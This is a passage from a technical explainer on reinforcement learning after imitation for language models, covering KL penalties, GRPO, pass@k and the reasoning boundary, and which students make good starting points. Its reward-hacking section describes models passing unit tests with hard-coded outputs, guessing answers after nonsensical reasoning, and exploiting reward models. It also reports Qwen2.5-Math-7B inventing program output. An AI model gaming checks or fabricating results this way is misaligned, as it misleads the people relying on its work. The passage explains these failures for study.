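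GRPO standardizes rewards, which makes the change larger still. At a success rate of 10%, the advantages of a success and a failure differ by 3.33, while the raw rewards differ by 1. If β is 0.5, solving once for the optimum with those advantages would give a success rate of about 99%. Real training takes small steps and may stop well before that. Mroueh proves that in an idealized version of GRPO, the success rate settles above its starting value, as long as that value is greater than zero.

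That condition is necessary because the formula multiplies p_ref(y), so if p_ref(y) is zero, p*(y) is zero whatever the reward. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no response has a probability of exactly zero. But multiplying a probability of 0.1% by 7.39 raises it to only about 0.7%, and if the probability is one in a trillion, the student will almost certainly never write the response during training, so no checker will reward it.

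The formula also shows how RL treats a method that the student copied but can't yet use well. In the earlier example, the student copied its teacher's 70–30 split between squaring and substituting, although it was far better at squaring, and solved the equation 59% of the time. With a β of 0.5, the optimum squares in about 90% of responses, substitutes in the rest, and succeeds 91% of the time. RL shifts the student towards the method it is better at. It also improves the student's use of both methods, raising the success rate of substitution from 10% to 45%.

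RL with this penalty minimizes the *reverse* KL divergence, D(p_θ‖p*), which averages over the student's own responses. This divergence rises sharply when the student writes something that p* makes unlikely, but only a little when the student leaves out something that p* includes, because a response the student never writes doesn't enter the average. If the student can match p* exactly, minimizing forward or reverse KL gives the same result. If it can't, minimizing reverse KL tends to concentrate the student on a few good responses, whereas minimizing forward KL would spread it over all of them.

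### Why the teacher stops being the ceiling

The teacher does not appear in these formulas. It affects the outcome through p_ref, which the imitation stage produced, but the rewards come from a check. According to Yang and colleagues, the teacher determines the direction of each update in imitation, while the environment determines it in RL with verifiable rewards.

Suppose the teacher always gets a question wrong and the student gets it right 5% of the time. Perfect imitation of the teacher would reduce the student's success rate to zero. RL with a reliable answer key would raise it to about 28% at a β of 0.5, and further at a lower β. The student is now limited by which solutions it can find by chance and which of those the check can verify.

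This is useful because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Solving √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x took two rounds of squaring and a fourth-degree equation, but confirming that x = 1 works takes one line of arithmetic. Finding two large primes that multiply to a given number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a calculator can check a proposed pair. Researchers call this difference the *generation–verification gap*. When the gap is wide, a developer can train a student to solve problems that neither the developer nor the teacher can solve. Many mathematics datasets don't use the gap this way, because they compare the student's answer with one that somebody already worked out. The student can still surpass the teacher on those questions, but it can't surpass the answer key, a limit that unit tests and proof checkers don't have.

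Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the gap to explain why RL with a learned reward model usually works better than training directly on human preferences. In many applications nobody has a mechanical check, so developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which is better, train a reward model to predict the choices, and then use RL to train the language model against the reward model. They could also train the language model on the pairs directly, for instance with DPO (direct preference optimization), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The advantage of RL is puzzling because the reward model learned about people's preferences only from the same pairs, and the student's own samples contain no new human judgments.

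The theorems imply no improvement under ideal conditions. If the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences, and training finds the exact optimum, both training methods give the same result.

Swamy and colleagues did find a difference in experiments. They trained Pythia language models to write summaries, using the same starting model, preference data and optimizer for both routes. In the indirect route, the language model wrote 25 summaries per text, the reward model ranked them, and training favored the top summary over the bottom one. GPT-4o judged the results, and the indirect route won by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. Its lead stayed about the same when they used less data. Nearly tripling the number of texts for which the model wrote its own summaries barely helped, which counts against more practice being the cause.

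Their explanation is that a good judge of summaries is simpler to learn than a good writer, so the available data is enough to learn the judge but not the writer. RL then only has to find a writer that satisfies a simple judge, which is a much smaller search than one over all possible writers. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best summary about as well as one of equal size.

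The explanation also predicts when RL should stop helping, and Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, which are hardly harder to write than to judge, RL's advantage shrank to about one percentage point. RL gave no improvement when they replaced the preference judgments with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the output in the same order. To predict that score, a model has to know the reference summary, and a model that knows it can write it out.

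Their account also implies that the advantage would vanish with unlimited data, since the pairs would then be enough to learn the writer directly. It depends on the reward model learning an accurate judge, and they point out that people sometimes disagree in ways no single score can represent. The experiments used one main task and fairly small models, and the RL stage used a version of DPO instead of GRPO, so the explanation is still a hypothesis for large reasoning models. It also addresses getting more out of the same data, which isn't the same as surpassing a teacher. When the reward comes from an answer key or a unit test, the puzzle is mostly resolved, because the check adds information that the teacher's outputs didn't contain.

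### Loss of variety

RL often makes a student's responses more alike as training goes on, but the optimum p* doesn't require this. It multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so if one correct method was nine times as common as another before training, it still is at the optimum.

Actual training doesn't preserve that ratio. A common method appears in more rollouts than a rare one and gets more of the upward updates, so its lead grows even though both earn the same reward. Without a KL penalty, nothing restores the balance, because a student that always uses the same correct method has the same average reward as one that uses ten different correct methods. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that variety keeps declining without the penalty.

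A penalty that is too weak may not help either. Dymetman trained a tiny model on three-symbol strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. The nine strings whose first and last symbols matched counted as correct. The model chose its last symbol by looking only at the middle one, so it could not learn the actual rule. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could get right by repeating one symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal distribution would have given about half of its probability to the six correct strings other than 000, 111 and 222. Another model with the same restriction could have kept much more of the variety, but the one with the best forward KL was correct only about 39% of the time.

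A language model is far more flexible than this, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Still, the argument plausibly explains why training would drift towards a few safe answers, since memorizing one correct response is easier than keeping many in the right proportions.

In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising the KL coefficient β delayed the collapse of GRPO training but substantially lowered accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* suggests that the KL penalty is worth using when the starting model is already capable, but can limit how much a weak one improves. Some developers leave the penalty out.

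Losing diversity among rollouts can stall training, since near-identical rollouts in a group tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves no nonzero advantages to learn from. It can also lower pass@k for large *k*, even while pass@1 rises.

### Reward hacking

A reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, so a student can sometimes earn it by doing something else. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, a student can write a program that passes its unit tests by recognizing the test inputs and returning hard-coded outputs. On the equation above, a student could reason nonsensically and then guess 1, because contest answers are often small whole numbers. The guess would earn the full reward, and training would reinforce the nonsensical reasoning along with it.

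Learned reward models are especially vulnerable to exploitation. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward model is always a proxy for people's preferences, and that a language model trained against one can exploit its scoring mistakes. Mechanical checks can be exploited in fewer ways, but Mroueh cites earlier work in which models hacked even verifiable rewards for obeying output constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

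The reweighting formula shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a faulty reward model gives a reward of 1 to honest correct answers, which make up 10% of responses, 2 to a trick that makes up 0.1%, and 0 to everything else. With β at 0.5, the trick rises to about 3% of responses at the optimum. With β at 0.1, it rises to 99.5%. A low β therefore makes sense only if the developer trusts the reward.

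Reward hacking and loss of variety are different problems, though both can leave the student writing the same thing over and over. Korbak and colleagues point out that a student can collapse onto one answer even when the reward is perfect, so fixing the reward would not prevent that collapse.

### Longer responses without better answers

A student's traces may keep getting longer during RL. Some of the extra length is useful because it leaves room to check a result or try another approach, but GRPO can also encourage length that doesn't help.

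The cause is the division by |y_i| in the objective, which spreads a rollout's advantage evenly over its tokens. If a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.58 has 500 tokens, each token gets ten times the penalty it would get in a failed rollout of 5,000 tokens. This favors longer rollouts among failures. The effect is reversed among successes, because each token of a short correct rollout gets a larger boost, so the bias towards length is strongest on questions the student mostly gets wrong.

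Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes the objective to correct for a bias towards longer responses, uses tokens more efficiently, *OR Else* reports. With the original objective, a rise in response length shows that the student is reasoning better only if its accuracy rises too.

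## Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or makes existing ability reliable

During RL, a student model can become more accurate by solving problems it couldn't solve before, or by more consistently solving problems it used to solve only occasionally. A score based on one attempt per problem can't distinguish between the two, so researchers give the model many attempts at each problem and check whether any succeeds.

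### Pass@k and the reasoning boundary

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, or *pass@k*, is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

The model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

A hypothetical benchmark has ten problems. Model A solves each with probability 0.2. Model B solves five with probability 0.9 and never solves the other five.

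| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 36% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 59% | 50% |
| 8 | 83% | 50% |
| 64 | about 100% | 50% |

Model B is more than twice as accurate as model A on a single attempt, but A overtakes it by the fourth attempt and eventually solves every problem. If RL turned A into B, it would more than double the model's single-attempt accuracy but halve the number of problems the model could solve at all.

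Researchers call the set of problems that a model can solve with many attempts its *reasoning boundary*, and they estimate it by pass@k at large *k*. The boundary depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 23% chance of solving it within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. With enough attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution, so the term is useful only when the number of attempts is practical.

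Nobody knows *p* exactly, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The usual method is to draw *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. Each selection is statistically equivalent to a fresh set of *k* attempts, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, half of all selections of eight include it, so the estimate of pass@8 is 50%, whereas the simpler formula would give 40%.

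### Base models at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RL. For mathematics, RL was applied directly to Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematical version of the 7B model, and Llama-3.1-8B, with no imitation stage first. Yue and colleagues tested these models on six mathematics benchmarks, with *k* up to 128 on the larger ones and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC school contests. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, where RL started from models that already had some fine-tuning.

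The RL models did better at small *k*, but the base models passed them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

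Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce, without adding new reasoning. As further evidence, they report that the base model assigns high probability to the RL model's responses, though they tested this on only two AIME problems.

Their own training run shows how large the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. They then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The table gives the results as percentages.

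| Training steps | Omni-MATH, held out: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By step 150, accuracy on the held-out problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by less than a point on those problems and risen slightly on MATH500. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three matched or narrowly beat the base model at *k* = 256 on the held-out problems, and all six beat it on MATH500. So the paper's claim that base models consistently win at large *k* is too strong. The results support the weaker claim that RL made the model much more reliable and hardly changed which problems it could solve.

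The larger losses came late, between steps 300 and 450, when pass@256 on the held-out problems fell by another 2.7 points. Over the same steps, accuracy on the training questions rose by 8.9 points, but accuracy on the held-out ones rose by only 1.2, so the model was probably memorizing more than it was learning. With 128 questions per step, it had gone through the 2,000 training questions about 29 times by step 450.

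*ProRL*, another 2025 paper, argues that prolonged RL can produce behaviors that the base model doesn't show even when sampled extensively. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL could eventually give a model abilities its base model lacks, and a long run on a small, fixed set of questions isn't a good test of that.

Imitation gave a different result. The 7B student that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored well above its own base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every *k* that Yue and colleagues plotted. They infer that imitation adds reasoning patterns the student lacked. The comparison is uneven, though, because the student learned from a far larger teacher. The patterns were also new only to the student, as R1 had already developed its reasoning, largely through RL.

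### Lucky guesses

One objection to these results is that a model can succeed by luck when *k* is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. A base model gives more varied answers than an RL-trained one, so it would benefit more from guessing.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. They removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the curves looked much the same on the 18 of 30 that remained. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems, those with an accuracy below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the RL model for four of six. On the hardest GSM8K questions that the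 models solved, the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25, respectively.

Deciding whether a solution's reasoning is sound takes some judgment. One AIME solution that the paper presents as correct adds four numbers to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The two errors cancel, and the model reaches the right answer, 73. The method is valid, but a strict grader would have failed the solution.

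Luck probably inflates the base models' scores on AIME at the largest *k*. But base models also overtook RL models on programming, where luck is a much less likely explanation because a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by accident.

### How RL can lose rare solutions

Ideal RL with a KL penalty would raise the success rate on every question that the student sometimes gets right, so pass@k would rise at every *k*. If pass@k falls, it must be because real training departs from that ideal.

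Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, uses the term *pass@k inversion* for the combination of higher pass@1 and lower pass@k at large *k*. Zhou attributes it to questions that the base model rarely solves, defined as those with a success rate between roughly 0.2% and 10%. For a question with a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer and so give no training signal. Meanwhile, training on other questions changes the same parameters and makes the student use its most common approaches more often, so the rare correct approach can disappear before any group contains it.

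In Zhou's simplified model, the student finishes training with a single approach to each question, either correct or incorrect, which it always uses. Suppose the student answers one question correctly half the time before training and every time afterward. Pass@1 rises by 50 points, but pass@256 barely changes because it was already close to 100%. Suppose it answers another question correctly 1% of the time before training and never afterward. Pass@1 falls by only one point, but pass@256 falls from 92% to zero. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question, pass@1 would rise by about 25 points and pass@256 would fall by about 46.

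To test this account, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with a modified form of GRPO. The frozen base model made eight attempts at each question. If none succeeded, a penalty kept the student close to the base model on that question; otherwise, training went ahead as usual. Across three training runs, the modified version had higher pass@1 and better results at large *k* than ordinary GRPO. In a separate analysis of 3,000 questions, ordinary GRPO lost rare solutions that the modified version kept.

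Those results match the theory's predictions, but they cover one model and measure the end result of training, not the process that led to it. Zhou's theory also predicts that more random sampling won't bring back a solution once its probability is close to zero. Yue and colleagues had already tried more random sampling, and it recovered only part of what was lost. They also found that adding a weak KL penalty for every question left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. This counts against the idea that a KL penalty preserves variety, and it may be a reason to protect only the questions at risk.

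### Building new skills from old ones

Zhou's method protects solutions that the base model already has. Testing whether RL can produce new ones is difficult on ordinary benchmarks, because outsiders rarely know what a model saw in pre-training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills they tested. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what they did.

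In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted problems with each function's definition in the prompt. It was then trained on its correct attempts with the definition removed, so it had to memorize the definition. In the second stage, the model predicted the output of nested functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and got a reward only for a correct final answer. Yuan and colleagues trained on one set of functions and tested on combinations of the others.

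Practice on single functions barely helped the model with nested ones, and its accuracy stayed below 25% for two functions and near zero for three or more. After RL on pairs, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never practiced chains that long. These gains depended on RL as well as on the questions. When Yuan and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it reached only 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% with RL, and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

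RL substantially raised pass@k on problems where the 8B model's pass@k had been close to zero. On easier problems, the model from before RL largely caught up when given enough attempts. The model may already have seen nested functions in pre-training, but if RL had only made an existing ability more reliable, the earlier model should have caught up on the harder problems too. Yuan and colleagues argue that this kind of gain is hard to see in average scores on mixed benchmarks, because base models can already solve most of the problems in them.

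Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found something similar in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, using a Transformer whose entire pre-training they controlled. They first trained it on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used RL with a reward for the final answer alone. It then solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts.

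Models don't always learn to combine skills through RL, though. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve individual problems in finite-field arithmetic and then had to chain three to five of them. When its imitation data included some two-part chains, RL improved it substantially on the longer ones. Without them, RL produced no improvement, even though the model knew every step. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a related result for chains of four string functions. A model trained directly with RL stayed below 3% accuracy, while one that first trained on examples of composition started RL at about 40% and reached about 50%, with half as many training tokens.

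*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' work. The starting points may explain much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with a general-purpose model that already solved a few nested problems, so RL had successes to reinforce.

RL has been less successful when a problem needs an idea the model doesn't already have. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and in most settings their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a different strategy. Gains were also limited on problems that combined two practiced skills, though Yuan and colleagues point out that the training never rewarded combining them. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4B model that wrote programs to simulate bouncing objects went from near zero to 60–70% on new combinations of features it had practiced separately, such as a moving box with gravity,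 but it struggled when the task required a different kind of solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports weak transfer to tasks that required operations missing from the training.

Models combine even familiar skills better in some arrangements than in others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had seen in training and to build expressions with new structures. They mastered expressions that divide into parts of similar size before deep, lopsided ones, and they still struggled with some of the lopsided structures.

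### Imitation and RL on the same questions

Yue and colleagues compared imitation and RL using models from different projects. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same base model and questions. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, presented at ICML 2026, reports such a comparison and concludes that RL is better at raising accuracy on a single attempt, while distillation extends the reasoning boundary more efficiently.

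The table gives results from *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) as average percent accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. The smallest student learned from a 1.5B model, and the others learned from a 14B Qwen model trained with RL. Each student imitated one response per question. The researchers did not have enough computing power to run RL after imitation on the larger models.

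| Student | Base model | Imitation | RL | Imitation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |

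RL beat imitation in seven of eight cases, and imitation followed by RL beat both wherever Javaheri and colleagues tried it. For the Qwen students, imitating first added too little to be strong evidence. A near-repeat of the 0.5B experiment elsewhere in the paper gives 40.6% for the combination, almost the same as RL alone. For Gemma and Llama, imitating first added between six and seven points, which is more convincing.

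They also measured pass@k up to *k* = 128 for three of the students, drawing 256 attempts per question. At large *k*, imitation raised the scores more than RL did. Imitation followed by RL gave the best accuracy and sometimes a higher pass@k.

The result for accuracy may not carry over to long reasoning traces. In their main accuracy tests, Javaheri and colleagues cut off responses at 2,048 tokens, about a third of the average length of DeepSeek's mathematics examples. When they replaced the 7B student's teacher with Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, the student's accuracy dropped from 80.1% to 54.4%, perhaps partly because answers were truncated. DeepSeek had found the opposite ranking on AIME, where its 32B student of R1 scored far higher than a similar model trained with RL alone. Which method gives higher single-attempt accuracy seems to depend on the teacher, the amount of data and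 the test.

The one exception in the table shows that RL can fail to correct a bad habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often "solves" problems by writing a Python program and making up its output. RL reinforced this habit because the invented output is often right. Imitation removed it, because the teacher's responses contained no such programs.

The ICML paper explains the overall pattern by describing distillation as mode-covering and RL as mode-seeking. Javaheri and colleagues support this with proofs that imitation minimizes forward KL and that RL with an added reward for variety minimizes reverse KL. The reverse KL is measured against an ideal teacher that gives correct answers far more often than wrong ones and gives every correct answer equally often.

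These proofs don't establish why pass@k changes as it does, and Javaheri and colleagues call that part of their explanation speculative. They suggest that RL loses rare solutions because reverse KL barely penalizes leaving them out. But a student flexible enough to match the ideal teacher would keep them. Zhou's explanation, that rare solutions vanish because rollouts miss them, could also account for the losses. Imitation may extend the boundary because a 14B teacher can solve problems that a 3B student can't. Measuring pass@k with a teacher no stronger than the student would help distinguish these explanations. Javaheri and colleagues tried teachers the same size as the student, but report only accuracy for those experiments.

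### What "beyond the teacher" can mean

The evidence best supports the claim that a student can surpass its teacher by becoming more reliable. A student doesn't need any new ability to beat its teacher on single attempts, because it may already solve many problems occasionally, and RL can make it solve them regularly. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of the held-out Omni-MATH problems with one attempt and 69.1% with 256. Yue and colleagues' longest run raised its single-attempt accuracy to only 28.3%, which left most of that gap unclosed. Students don't always beat their teachers, though. Javaheri and colleagues' smallest student finished at 41.6%, while its teacher scored 64.6%.

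"Beyond the teacher" can also mean solving problems that the teacher fails. This is quite likely on a single attempt, since two models with different pre-training will fail on different problems. It is less clear whether a student can solve problems that its teacher can't solve even with hundreds of attempts. These experiments mostly compare a student with an earlier version of itself, and none of them tests which problems lie outside the teacher's reasoning boundary. The string and symbol experiments show that RL can take a model past its own starting boundary. This makes it plausible that RL could also take a student past its teacher's boundary, but doesn't demonstrate it.

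In the strongest sense, adding new ability means that the student finds methods its teacher never used. Experimental evidence supports this for new combinations of skills the student already has, mainly in artificial tasks and when the student sometimes combined those skills successfully before RL. The same experiments showed little or no improvement for methods that need an unfamiliar operation or a different kind of strategy.

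## What makes an imitating model a good starting point for reinforcement learning

RL mostly strengthens what a student already does some of the time, so its results depend heavily on what the student can do when imitation ends. The student has to solve hard problems at least occasionally, and its rollouts have to differ enough for RL to compare them usefully. It also helps if the student checks its work and abandons approaches that aren't working, because a longer trace then gives it more chances to find the answer.

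### Checking and backtracking

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, under the same RL training. The task was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

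The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before RL, and its checking and backtracking increased as its score rose. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the habits more often than the smaller Llama but still rarely backtracked.

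Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used chosen habits, and trained Llama to imitate them before RL. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved substantially during RL and matched or exceeded the original Qwen. When the examples instead contained placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so longer responses alone don't explain the gain.

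Imitation examples that all ended in wrong answers prepared a model for RL as well as correct ones did. Li and colleagues had found that wrong answers do little harm to imitation, and this result extends their finding to the RL that follows. This makes sense because the model's answers are all checked during RL.

When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Countdown involves a lot of trial and error, so RL on a different task might strengthen different habits.

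Llama could also learn the habits without Countdown examples. Gandhi and colleagues continued its pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text rich in the four habits, and it then improved about as much as Qwen during RL. A version trained on text without the habits improved little. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten both sets of documents, so exposure to Qwen's writing can't explain the difference.

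These experiments cover one game and RL on 3B models, but they suggest a reason R1-Zero didn't need an imitation stage. Its much larger base model may already have had enough of these habits for RL to strengthen.

### Why the best imitator may not be the best starting point

Developers often choose among imitating models by their benchmark scores. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether this works. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with imitation and then GRPO, and measured them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of Llama 3 8B runs, the score after imitation explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Models that scored higher after imitation tended to score higher after RL, but the model with the top imitation score often wasn't the best choice.

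Two ways of raising the imitation score made the model a worse starting point for RL. Eight passes over a dataset used four times as much compute as two and gave a higher score, but a visibly worse result after RL. Training on the shortest examples raised the score quickly because they were close to what the model already wrote, but the model finished RL well below one trained on a random selection.

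Two other measurements predicted the outcome better. One is the imitation loss on teacher responses that the student has not trained on. With enough repetition, this held-out loss rises even while the benchmark score improves, a sign that the student is memorizing particular responses. The other is pass@64, which also reflects problems that the student solves only occasionally and RL could make it solve regularly.

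The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the score after RL. A value of 1 means the predicted order of the models was exactly right.

| What varied during imitation | Model | Score on one attempt | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
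| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is missing from the last two rows because some datasets are simply easier to predict than others.

Measuring pass@64 takes at least 64 attempts per problem, which uses a lot of compute when traces are long, but it can still save time because Kang and colleagues' RL runs took up to five days each. They tested only mathematics and GRPO, so the same measurements may not work as well for other cases, such as a student model that will learn to use software tools.

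### More teacher data, with a shrinking advantage

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA were more optimistic about imitation scores. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, they collected R1's solutions to mathematics and programming problems, built seven training sets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each. Models trained on larger sets performed better. Adding new problems seemed to help more than adding solutions to the same problems, although seven sets give limited evidence for separating the two effects.

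Two of these students then went through the same mathematics RL. The one trained on the largest set started 6.6 points ahead on AIME 2024 and finished 1.6 points ahead. On programming problems, its lead shrank from 5.5 points to 1.6. RL closed most of the gap, though the extra imitation still helped. But DeepSeek's own 7B student of R1 went through the same training and still finished substantially behind the best student on AIME 2025.

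Stronger students didn't necessarily gain less from RL. NVIDIA's full RL recipe, which also included programming, raised the best student's score on AIME 2025 by 16.4 points, from 48.4% to 64.8%. The earlier *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a gain of 14.6 points on the same test for DeepSeek's student, which started about nine points lower.

These findings are more compatible with Kang and colleagues' than they first appear. Liu and colleagues compared a few students trained on different amounts of data, while the misleading scores in Kang and colleagues' study came largely from repeated data and easy examples. The two studies do disagree about how often to repeat the data. Liu and colleagues found that scores improved until the fifth or sixth pass, and they suggest that some overfitting helps a student write long traces without early mistakes. But they chose when to stop by the score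 after imitation, so they didn't show that five passes make a better starting point for RL than two. Kang and colleagues trained the 12B Mistral model on the same dataset and found that going beyond two passes brought no further benefit after RL.

Liu and colleagues also found that the student improved more when RL began with a short limit on response length. They first set the limit at 8,000 tokens, which about 30% of the student's responses initially exceeded. During this stage, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and the AIME 2025 score fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. But after the next stage, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the score rose to 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a student that had skipped the 8,000-token stage. They suspect that R1's traces were too long and complicated for a 7B model, which first had to learn to reason more compactly. Extending the short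 stage brought no further benefit, so extra training time alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The rollouts also need the right amount of variety. Developers control this partly through the *temperature* τ, a setting that changes the token probabilities before software draws from them:

$$p_\tau(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

where *v* is one possible token and the sum runs over all of them. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 0.975 and 0.025, so the student tries the less likely token only a quarter as often. Raising the temperature above 1 has the opposite effect.

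Liu and colleagues trained copies of the student through the 16,000-token stage at three temperatures. The copy trained at 0.6 reached 52.4% on AIME 2025, while those at 0.85 and 1.0 reached 56.8% and 56.7%. On AIME 2024, the copy trained at 0.85 did best by more than two points. They recommend a temperature that keeps the average entropy near 0.3, roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Their claim that better imitators are still ahead after RL depends on tuning the temperature.

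With this preparation, RL improved pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy. The final model scored higher than the student it started from at every *k* from 8 to 128. On AIME 2025, the gain shrank from 8.3 points at *k* = 8 to 1.2 at *k* = 128, but on one version of LiveCodeBench it was still 5 points at *k* = 128. On each of two LiveCodeBench versions, the final model also solved more than ten problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues had often found the starting model ahead at large *k* instead. The better starting point may partly explain the difference, but the two projects also used different questions and RL settings.

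### Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, stage by stage

Most published recipes report only a final score, but Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, tested Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-Mini after every stage of its training as a mathematics model. They assembled about 10 million responses to mathematics questions, many of them written by R1. The model first imitated correct responses to a wide range of questions until it stopped improving, then imitated correct responses to a smaller set of harder questions. They then trained it with DPO, using correct responses as the preferred examples and wrong ones, which developers usually throw away, as the rejected examples. The last stage was RL with verifiable rewards.

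| Stage completed | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Imitation, wide range of questions | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| Imitation, harder selection | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| RL | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

Imitation and DPO supplied 40 of the 47.5 points gained on AIME, and RL supplied the other 7.5. RL came last, when the student had already made most of the easier gains, so it may have been able to add more if it had come earlier.

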